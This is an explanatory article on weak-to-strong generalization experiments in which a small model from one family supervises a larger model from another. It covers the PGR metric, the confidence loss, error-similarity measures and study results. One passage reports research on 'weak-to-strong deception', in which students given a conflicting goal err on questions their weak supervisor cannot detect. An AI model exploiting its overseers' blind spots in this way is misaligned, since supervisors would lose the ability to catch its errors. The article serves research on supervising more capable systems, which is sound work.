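# Weak-to-strong experiments with supervisors and students from different model families

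## What is a cross-family weak-to-strong experiment?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a large language model, called the strong student, on labels from a smaller, less capable model, called the weak supervisor. They then measure how far the student surpasses the supervisor. AI developers expect that people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and that their guidance will contain mistakes. The experiment is a small-scale analogy for this problem, with the weak supervisor in the place of the people. A team at OpenAI introduced the design in December 2023.

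A weak-to-strong experiment is cross-family when the supervisor and student come from different model families, such as a small Qwen model from Alibaba and a larger Llama model from Meta. Such pairs are relevant to two easily confused questions. One is whether a student gains more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. The other is whether using different families causes their mistakes to differ.

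### The procedure

The researchers need a task with known right answers, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. They also need two pretrained models, which have learned to predict text from a very large corpus but have not been trained on this task.

1. They split the training examples into two halves and set a separate test set aside.
2. They fine-tune the small model on the first half, using the true labels. (To fine-tune a model is to continue its training on a narrower task.) This gives the weak supervisor.
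3. They run the supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are usually probabilities, such as 0.8 for "correct", and go by the name of soft labels.
4. They fine-tune the large model on the second half, using only the supervisor's labels. This gives the strong student.
5. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. The test score of this copy is the strong ceiling.

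Finally they score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model against the true answers in the test set.

The split is needed because the supervisor has trained on the correct answers to the first half, so its labels there would look better than its labels on new questions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that established this design, also kept related examples together, so that two questions about the same passage were never in different halves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with models from different families. It had 10,000 training examples per dataset, each randomly assigned to a half, and 5,000 test examples. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same sequence as the field's usual pipeline.

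The procedure does not have to change for a cross-family pair. The student receives only a number from the supervisor for each piece of text, so the two models need not have the same vocabulary or internal structure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Its researchers used an additional portion of data, also labelled by the supervisor, to decide when to stop training the student. True labels would have made a better stopping rule, but someone supervising a more capable system would not have them.

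Burns and colleagues argue that the student can outperform its supervisor because the large model has already acquired most of the relevant ability in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to apply it to. They call this elicitation. EleutherAI gives a Bayesian version of the idea. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, since those rules generated them. But the student starts with a strong prior in favour of the truth, and with limited training that prior can outweigh the evidence from the labels.

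### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 70% on the test set, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points and the student covers 5 of them, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%.

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including the errors, would have a PGR of 0, so a student can only beat its supervisor by imitating it imperfectly. A PGR of 1 means that the faulty labels worked as well as true ones. A PGR below 0 means that the student did worse than its supervisor. In the example, a student score of 68% gives a PGR of −0.2. A PGR above 1 means that the student beat the ceiling, as it would with a score of 82% (PGR 1.2). Goel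 and colleagues argue that this can happen because a supervisor may get some items right that the large model gets wrong even after training on true labels. A student that learned enough of this complementary knowledge would beat the ceiling.

For that reason Goel and colleagues instead report the weak-to-strong gain, which is the student's accuracy after training on weak labels minus its accuracy before. (To measure the accuracy before, they fit a classifier head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal state into a yes or a no.) They give the example of a student that starts at 60%, learns from a 70% supervisor and reaches 75%. Its gain is 15 points. With a ceiling of 80%, its PGR is 0.5, as in the example above. If the student had started at 74%, its PGR would still be 0.5, but its gain would be 1 point. A study that finds larger gains under some condition has therefore not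 shown that PGR is higher under that condition, and several of the disagreements about cross-family supervision depend on this distinction.

PGR can be calculated from any score, not only accuracy. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Researchers also still use PGR as a target for new methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on one pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. But a PGR is specific to a pair of models and a task, and the best of Claude's methods brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model.

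### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from what they call the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The series did not include the released models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family with roughly the ability of GPT-2. Every language-model pair was same-family in an unusually strict sense, because all the models had the same general architecture and pretraining dataset as GPT-4.

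The first of three kinds of task was a set of 22 public language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, converted to yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, and the share recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

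Results were weaker in chess, where the models had to name the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and exceeded 40% only where supervisor and student were fairly close in size. For a given supervisor, a larger student recovered less of the gap, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train assistants like ChatGPT. On this task, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

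Both Goel and colleagues and EleutherAI took their tasks mainly from the list of language datasets, where the effect had been strongest, so we can infer little about chess or reward models from their cross-family results.

The original paper includes one pairing of unrelated models, in a side experiment on images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for DINO, a newer vision model pretrained without category labels. The researchers left DINO unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal features. With the larger of two DINO models, AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect does not require related models, at least in vision.

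### The confidence loss

Students copy some of their supervisors' errors. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when the student did best on the true labels would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Choosing the stopping point this way is cheating, since the student is not supposed to benefit from true labels, but it shows how much performance is lost in the later stages of training. Their remedy, the auxiliary confidence loss, also appears in the cross-family studies.

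A loss is the quantity that training drives down. The usual one here is cross-entropy (CE), which is large when a model puts little probability on the answer in the label. The confidence loss adds a second term:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α · CE(student's prediction, student's hardened prediction)

Hardening a prediction means rounding it to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The weight α sets how much the student's own hardened prediction counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the formula is equivalent to training the student on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and that hardened prediction. Suppose the supervisor's label is 0.7 for "yes" and the student currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, which hardens to 0. With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.35, which is still a "no", whereas ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.7 and so towards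 changing its answer.

Two details keep the student from simply confirming its initial predictions. Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues gradually raise α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so that the weak labels dominate early on. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This threshold assumes that the proportion of right answers is known, which is reasonable for balanced yes-or-no questions but hard to arrange for open-ended text.

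For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's own summary, reports that GPT-4 typically performs between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when a GPT-2-level model supervises it using this loss.

That last point matters for the cross-family work, which mostly uses small models. EleutherAI compared the two losses on its Qwen and Llama pair. The confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss for all their pairs, so each student learned partly from its own output, and this affected the results along with the supervisor's labels.

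### What counts as a model family

A model family is a set of models that one developer has released under one name, usually with related pretraining data, architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes). Tokenizers differ between families. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) lists vocabularies of about 128,000 units for Llama 3.2, 152,000 for Qwen2.5 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. Post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, varies between developers and also within a family, since most developers publish both base and chat versions.

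Researchers disagree on how much the models in a family have in common. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) treats architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture as fixed within a family, so that only size varies. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a family is a set of models from the same provider that typically share some features and differ in others. The looser definition fits actual families better, because they vary in how much their models share. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that the models in Pythia, a research series, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. That is one extreme. The same study groups Llama 2 and Llama 3 into a single family, although they are separate generations. Training data can differ considerably even within one generation. According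 to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the smallest Gemma 3 model on 2 trillion tokens and the largest on 14 trillion.

Family names can also mislead in other ways. Gemma 3 has the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, which Google sells under a different name. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the Anthropic contest, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a Qwen1.5 chat model with a Qwen3 base model, which share a family name but differ in generation and post-training. Some models within a family are more closely related than their shared name suggests. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher (*Gemma 2*, 2024). Meta did something similar with the two small Llama 3.2 models, which learned in pretraining from the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, according to their model card as NVIDIA reproduces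 it. So when Goel and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B supervise Llama 3.1 8B, the supervisor had already been trained on outputs from its student's model line.

Researchers cross families because two models with a common origin may share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, more often give the same wrong answer. A same-family test could therefore understate what weak supervision achieves, if the student tends to make the supervisor's errors anyway, or overstate it, if common training makes the supervisor's labels unusually easy for the student to learn from.

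## How alike are models from different families?

Two models can have the same accuracy and fail on quite different questions. The share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes, because it mostly reflects how accurate the models are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. Two models with 50% accuracy and unrelated errors match on only 50%. The first pair would look much more alike by this measure, although the errors are unrelated in both pairs.

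### Error consistency

Error consistency corrects for this by subtracting the overlap that the two accuracies would produce by chance. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. The formula is:

k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The observed overlap is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected overlap is what that share would be if each model kept its accuracy but their errors were unrelated.

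Suppose the accuracies are 80% and 70%. By chance, both models would be right on 56% of items (0.8 × 0.7) and wrong on 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so the expected overlap is 0.62. If the observed overlap is 0.74, k is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. A k of 0 means the models overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative k means they tend to fail on different items.

This pair cannot reach a k of 1. The two models' accuracies differ by 10 percentage points, so they must differ on at least 10% of the items. Their overlap can be at most 0.90, and k at most 0.74. A low k can therefore partly reflect a difference in ability.

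Error consistency also doesn't account for question difficulty. Suppose two models each get 90% of the easy half of a test right and 50% of the hard half, with unrelated errors within each half. Their overall accuracy is 70%, which gives an expected overlap of 0.58, but the observed overlap is 0.66, so k is 0.19. It is positive only because both models do worse on the same questions, as almost any two models would. We should expect positive values even for unrelated models, so a single value means little until we compare it with the values for other pairs.

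### CAPA

Goel and colleagues extended error consistency into a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It has the same form, (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), but defines the two terms differently:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the answer options o

expected = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) · (1 − p̄₂) · average over questions of 1 / (n − 1)

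Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer, and n is the number of options. The observed term is the chance the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected term is the same chance for two unrelated models that give the right answer probabilities p̄₁ and p̄₂ and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.

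CAPA distinguishes between different wrong answers. If the right answer is A and one model chooses B while the other chooses C, error consistency counts a match because both are wrong, while CAPA counts a disagreement. CAPA also accounts for confidence. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right only for the first question. Both models choose it both times, so they both get the first question right and the second wrong, and error consistency is 1. CAPA is only 0.21, because both models split their probability between the options.

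Because CAPA uses the models' confidence, a low score can mean that the models are unsure rather than that their errors differ. For example, if two identical models assign a probability of 0.8 to the right answer on every yes-or-no question, the observed and expected terms are both 0.68, so their CAPA is 0.

The cross-family experiments by Goel and colleagues and by EleutherAI use yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. On such questions, CAPA differs from error consistency only in using the models' probabilities, and Goel and colleagues found that these added little in their own weak-to-strong data.

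### Internal representations and writing style

Error consistency and CAPA compare behaviour. Other measures compare internal representations, meaning the patterns of activity that a text produces inside each network. These need access to the network's internals, so outsiders cannot apply them to models that companies offer only through an interface. Goel and colleagues prefer behavioural measures for this reason, and because the results are easier to interpret. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues' argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. The reverse need not hold, since two models can reach the same wrong answer through different mechanisms.

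Work on representations suggests that models from different families are somewhat alike. Kim and colleagues cite one study that translated between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, and another that found similar activity at similar depths in many networks. They suggest that these similarities may explain why models make similar mistakes, but they did not test the idea.

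*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts and checked which pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Once ability was controlled for, how close two models' answers were in meaning did not predict how many wrong answers they shared. A measure of shared text patterns, based on how well a compression program could use one answer to shorten another, was a slightly better predictor. Pairs that were further apart on this measure shared somewhat fewer errors (a rank correlation of −0.15).

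### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also examined how similarity changes with ability. They took the published answers of 130 models, all from 2024 or earlier, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, and from 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers.

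On both tests, the models' errors were more alike in the more accurate groups. The trend held in every MMLU-Pro subject and in most of the BBH tasks, which have at most 250 questions each. The trend also appeared with error consistency, but not with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares probabilities without correcting for accuracy.

The researchers checked three possible explanations:

- **Difficulty.** More capable models might look alike because the questions they still get wrong are the hard ones. But when Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models had answered them correctly, average similarity was nearly flat, with a slight rise for the hardest. That makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, although they averaged over models of all abilities and so did not show the trend at each level of difficulty.
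- **Instruction tuning.** This is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction datasets.
- **Architecture.** Falcon3 Mamba is built on a different design from the transformer, which nearly all language models use. Its base version had a CAPA of 0.06 with the Falcon3 transformer, and of 0.02 and 0.01 with transformers from Meta (Llama) and Mistral. After instruction tuning, the two Falcon models had a CAPA of 0.11. But the tuned Falcon transformer was closer to the tuned Llama and Mistral models (0.17 and 0.16) than to its own sibling.

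The last comparison involves very few models, but it is a case in which architecture and tuning together outweighed the family name.

This trend is about models of roughly equal accuracy. It implies that leading models from different companies will increasingly make the same mistakes, but it does not show how similar a small supervisor is to a much larger student, which is the relevant comparison for a weak-to-strong experiment.

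### How much a shared developer or architecture predicts

Kim and colleagues asked what makes some pairs of models more alike than others. They studied 349 models from the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, and 71 from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair, they took the questions both models got wrong and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. The average was 42% on Hugging Face, where random choice among the wrong options would give about 13%, and 60% on HELM, where it would give 33%.

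A regression then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair added to this rate, with the others held constant. The last row sums the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

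On HELM, two accurate models from different companies would thus share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing both a company and an architecture has a larger effect than accuracy, possibly because the list includes many versions of published models that other people have fine-tuned. These are much more closely related than two products of one company usually are. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the effect of a shared company was not statistically significant.

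On yes-or-no questions, this rate would be 100% for every pair of models, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. For such questions, we need to know whether the models get the same ones wrong. Kim and colleagues also report the rate of agreement over all questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, which does capture this. On that measure, a shared company adds 7.9 points on Hugging Face and 2.6 on HELM, so the company label is still informative, though the size of the increase still differs between the two leaderboards.

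Models with different names may also be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. The figure for two closely related Llama models was 97%.

### Measurements from 2026

Several studies compare pairs of models within and across families, most of them to find out whether a panel of models is more reliable than a single one. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) covers models that solve mathematics and science problems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two chatbot replies. The frontier models among them were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three versions of Gemini. In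 *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), four open models received the same evidence on 300 factual claims and gave a verdict on each.

The first three studies report correlations between errors and the last reports error consistency, so the table is best read across each row.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
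| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hossain and colleagues, general replies | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety of replies | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.52 (average of five pairs) |

Only the first row shows a clear family effect. *Hidden Clones* also reports that an algorithm partly recovered the true families by grouping the models by their errors alone. The difference in the second row depends on one of its five benchmarks, the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest. Without it, both averages would be 0.49. Errors were more correlated across families than within them on three of the five benchmarks.

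In the study by Hossain and colleagues, all the same-family pairs are Gemini models, so the comparison may tell us more about Gemini than about model families. More strikingly, errors were less correlated between models of very different ability. On general replies, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.20 among the open models. Part of this gap arises because models with very different error rates cannot have perfectly correlated errors. But with the accuracies in this study, the correlation could have been as high as about 0.5, so the frontier models really were failing on different items.

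Item difficulty explains some of the similarity between frontier models. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the open models found each item, the average correlation between frontier models on general replies stayed at 0.47. When they instead measured difficulty by the other frontier models' failures, the average correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.28 on general replies and from 0.42 to 0.19 on safety questions. The second adjustment may remove too much, because it would count a blind spot shared by all the frontier models as difficulty.

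The values behind the average in the table's last row range from 0.28 to 0.78. The highest is between Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which come from different companies. It is close to the 0.83 that Pavlíček and colleagues found between the smaller Qwen model's verdicts and the majority vote of five more readings by the same model. The two larger models seem to agree because both are cautious. They reached a definite verdict on only 146 and 159 of the 300 claims, and for the rest they usually answered that there was not enough information. The smaller Qwen model reached a definite verdict on 203. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that a family name is a poor measure of diversity. They tested only one task and one prompt, and they had developed the prompt on the smaller Qwen model.

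Two other papers measured how strongly errors correlate between models. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors in estimating unknown quantities had a correlation of 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.59 between different models. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of these correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures are hard to interpret because two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

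Models from the same family share some errors that question difficulty does not explain. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) fitted a statistical model of how hard each question was and examined the remaining errors. Of 276 pairs of language models, the two most similar pairs were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models.

### Is a different family a good proxy for different errors?

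Coming from different families is only weak evidence that two models make different errors. Models from the same family tend to share more mistakes, especially when one is a modified version of the other, but the effect is often small. Differences in ability, tuning and readiness to commit to an answer can outweigh it. Some of the similarity within families comes from shared training data or from being built on the same earlier model, and models from different companies can have these in common too.

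A shared family is probably an even weaker sign of similarity in weak-to-strong pairs, because the supervisor and student also differ in size. The two Qwen models in the fact-checking study had an error consistency of 0.52, far below the 0.83 for one model compared with itself. A same-family supervisor may therefore already make many mistakes that its student would not. A supervisor from another family would not necessarily make more of them, since the smaller Qwen model's error consistency with Gemma was 0.51, about the same as with the larger Qwen model.

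Whether dissimilar errors help a student is a separate question, and testing it requires measuring similarity for each pair of models on each task. Goel and colleagues did this before training their students. But both error consistency and CAPA require the true answers. Where those are missing, the models' family names might be one of the few clues to how similar their errors are.

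## Which cross-family pairs have been tested, and did students beat their supervisors?

On yes-or-no questions, students have usually beaten supervisors from other families. Results are less consistent when students train on preferences between chatbot replies, and students trained to write out answers sometimes perform worse than they did before training. Few of the studies were designed to compare families. In most, researchers were testing a training method and needed one small model and one large one.

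### Same-family results for comparison

The version of the experiment that needs the least compute uses GPT-2, a series of four models that OpenAI released in 2019, and is now mainly of historical interest. In one public reproduction with OpenAI's code, the smallest GPT-2 supervised the next size up, GPT-2 medium, on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The supervisor scored 65.0%, the student 65.5% and the ceiling model 69.9%, a PGR of about 0.10. Of the 1,000 test questions, the student got about five more right than its supervisor, and a fresh copy of the smallest model, trained on the same labels, got two more right. These differences are small enough to be chance.

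*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested a more recent same-family pair, with Llama 3.2 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B on text classification. Averaged over three runs, the student beat its supervisor by half a point, 70.2% to 69.7%. The ceiling was only 71.3%, so that half point gave a PGR of 0.31. In a second version, with a shift in the data, the student's lead was about the same (68.6% to 68.2%), but the ceiling was 72.2% and PGR was only 0.11. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is this small, small changes in score cause large changes in PGR.

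### GPT-2 supervisors and Qwen students

The code that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI released supports the four GPT-2 models and four first-generation Qwen models. For a full run, its plotting notebook lists all four GPT-2 models and the Qwen models with 1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The script trains each model on labels from every earlier model in the list. That makes 21 pairs, of which 12 are cross-family, with a GPT-2 supervisor and a Qwen student.

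However, the results show little about the effect of model family. OpenAI published charts for five datasets, but the plotting code calculates one median PGR for each loss function, pooling the 12 cross-family pairs with the nine same-family ones. The developers also warn that the code is not well tested and that its settings differ from those in the paper. They have found that it gives similar results only with large differences in model size and several repeated runs.

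*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports results for one of these mixed pairs. It used OpenAI's code and default settings to train Qwen 14B twice on each of three tasks, once on labels from GPT-2 and once on labels from Qwen 1.8B, with at most 10,000 weak labels per task. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA tests commonsense understanding of short narratives. The table shows the results of ordinary training on the weak labels.

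| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor score | Student score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| SciQ | Qwen 1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |
| BoolQ | Qwen 1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen 1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.21 |

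All six students beat their supervisors. On SciQ and CosmosQA, PGR was almost the same for both supervisors, but the other measures differed. On SciQ, the student beat its supervisor by 13 points with GPT-2 and by only 4 with Qwen 1.8B, but it scored 10 points higher with Qwen. We cannot attribute any of these differences to model family, because GPT-2 was 12 to 19 points less accurate than Qwen 1.8B.

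On BoolQ, GPT-2's student scored 62.2% with the confidence loss, below its supervisor, for a PGR of −0.11. With the Qwen supervisor, the same loss raised PGR to 0.33. About 62% of the answers in the published BoolQ data are "yes". If the test set kept that proportion, GPT-2 had learned little that its student could use, and the student did no better than a model that always answers "yes".

### A Qwen supervisor and a Llama student

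EleutherAI tested only one pair, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, on 25 datasets. These were OpenAI's list, with two versions of SciQ, and two additions. On four of them (three ethics datasets and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions), the supervisor, student and ceiling model all had an AUC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 others. If it were equally likely to do better or worse on each dataset, the probability of this would be about one in two million. The datasets are not fully independent, so the true probability is higher, but chance is not a plausible explanation.

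The 21 wins are on AUC. A student can rank the examples better without giving more right answers, so the number of wins on accuracy may differ. These students also trained with the confidence loss, at an α of 0.5, and with LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small set of added parameters. LoRA may have made it harder for the students to copy their supervisors' errors.

EleutherAI then tried to improve on this procedure, mostly without success. In one experiment, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of Llama learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also tried changing the loss function, for example by penalising uncertain predictions or skipping examples on which the student was already confident. None of the changes was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy, though the confidence loss came closest.

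In the remaining experiments, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the weak labels from Llama's internal activity. They used the probes to answer the test questions directly, to remove the 10% of weak labels that differed most from a probe's predictions, or to replace the weak labels altogether. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets.

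EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly all of the large model's knowledge about these tasks. Its experiments can't rule out that an untested method would do better. EleutherAI also cautions that its negative results may not hold for larger models.

Goel and colleagues followed EleutherAI's setup with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks of the same kind, to test whether the similarity of the two models' errors predicts the student's gain. Outside language, the main example is still the AlexNet and DINO pair. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) paired AlexNet with a model from the newer DINOv2 series to test a method that replaces the single supervisor with several specialised ones.

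### Training on preferences

Reward modelling gave the weakest results of the three kinds of task in the original experiments. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested it with GPT-2 models as supervisors. The students were larger GPT-2 models and two models from OPT, an older Meta family, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The models had to judge which of two replies was less harmful, and most students beat their supervisors. The supervisors trained on 4,000 examples with true labels, the students trained on 4,000 with weak labels, and the test set had 4,000 examples.

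Yang, Shen and colleagues then tested preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better reply more probable than the worse one. The students now learned only which reply the supervisor preferred, not how confident it was. Mistral 7B was added as a student. With the two smallest GPT-2 models as supervisors, the students did worse than their supervisors. Larger supervisors helped, but the students still did not consistently beat them. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and their conclusions do not distinguish between same-family and cross-family pairs.

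Mistral 7B was more accurate when a GPT-2 model supervised it through an intermediate model than when GPT-2 supervised it directly. GPT-2 first supervised a mid-sized model, such as one from OPT, which then supervised Mistral. This kind of chain can work even when the model family changes at both steps.

The study mainly examined what the researchers call weak-to-strong deception. They gave students a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness, and identified the questions that students got wrong because of it. They then measured the share of these questions on which the large model, after training on true labels, was confidently right and the supervisor was not. In reward modelling this share was usually at least a fifth, sometimes more than half, and it grew with the capability gap. A supervisor would be unlikely to detect these errors. But "deception" is too strong a word for this measure,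 since a student can lose accuracy on such questions without any information about which questions its supervisor can answer.

### Writing out answers

In all the language experiments so far, the student chose between two options. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) tested whether the method also works for mathematics problems that require a written solution. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The student was Llama 2 70B, and the supervisors were Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, so one pair was same-family and two were cross-family. The student learned from the supervisors' written solutions instead of from labels.

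Training the student on all of the supervisor's solutions worked poorly. Yang, Ma and Liu got much better results by discarding most of the doubtful ones. They showed the student four of the supervisor's solutions as examples, had it solve the remaining problems, and kept only the problems on which both models reached the same final answer. With Gemma 2B as the supervisor, training on the problems they kept raised the GSM8K score by 27 points over training on all of the supervisor's solutions. A second stage trained the student to prefer its own more confident solutions to the supervisor's likely mistakes, which added another 8.5 points.

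This filter should work best when the two models make different mistakes, because their agreement would be weak evidence of a right answer if they often made the same ones. The result with Gemma shows that the filter can work across families, but the three supervisors also differed in ability, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of family.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, used weak solutions from the same study to fine-tune two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so every pair was cross-family. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not benefit from plain training with any of the three supervisors on either set of problems, and its accuracy often fell well below its level before fine-tuning.

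Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats an untrained copy of itself. This is a stricter test than beating the supervisor when the student starts out ahead, and the results reported for most of the experiments above don't show whether their students would pass. The choice of student probably matters here, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a finished chat model that could already solve many of these problems, so faulty solutions could hurt its performance more than a base model's.

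In another of their experiments, four small models (Falcon 7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B) answered questions in the style of a pirate, and the student had to learn the style without losing accuracy. Falcon, for example, wrongly answered that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*; the actor was Paul Newman. Before training, GPT-3.5 Turbo could list several rhymes for "instruct". After plain training on Falcon's answers, it replied to the same request in pirate language but gave no rhymes.

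To fix this, the researchers used a method similar to the first step of the mathematics filter. They showed the student some of the supervisor's answers, had it write new answers to the training questions, and then fine-tuned it on those. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given examples of Falcon's style, correctly named Paul Newman and still answered in a pirate's style. On mathematics, the method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo above its starting accuracy, but GPT-4o mini gained little.

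GPT-4o graded answers to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, scoring content and style from 1 to 10. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini scored 7.1 to 7.6 for content with the new method, depending on the supervisor. When the supervisor first trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini, the content scores were 2.9 to 5.3. An intermediate model had helped Mistral in the harmlessness experiments, but here it still passed on many of the supervisor's errors.

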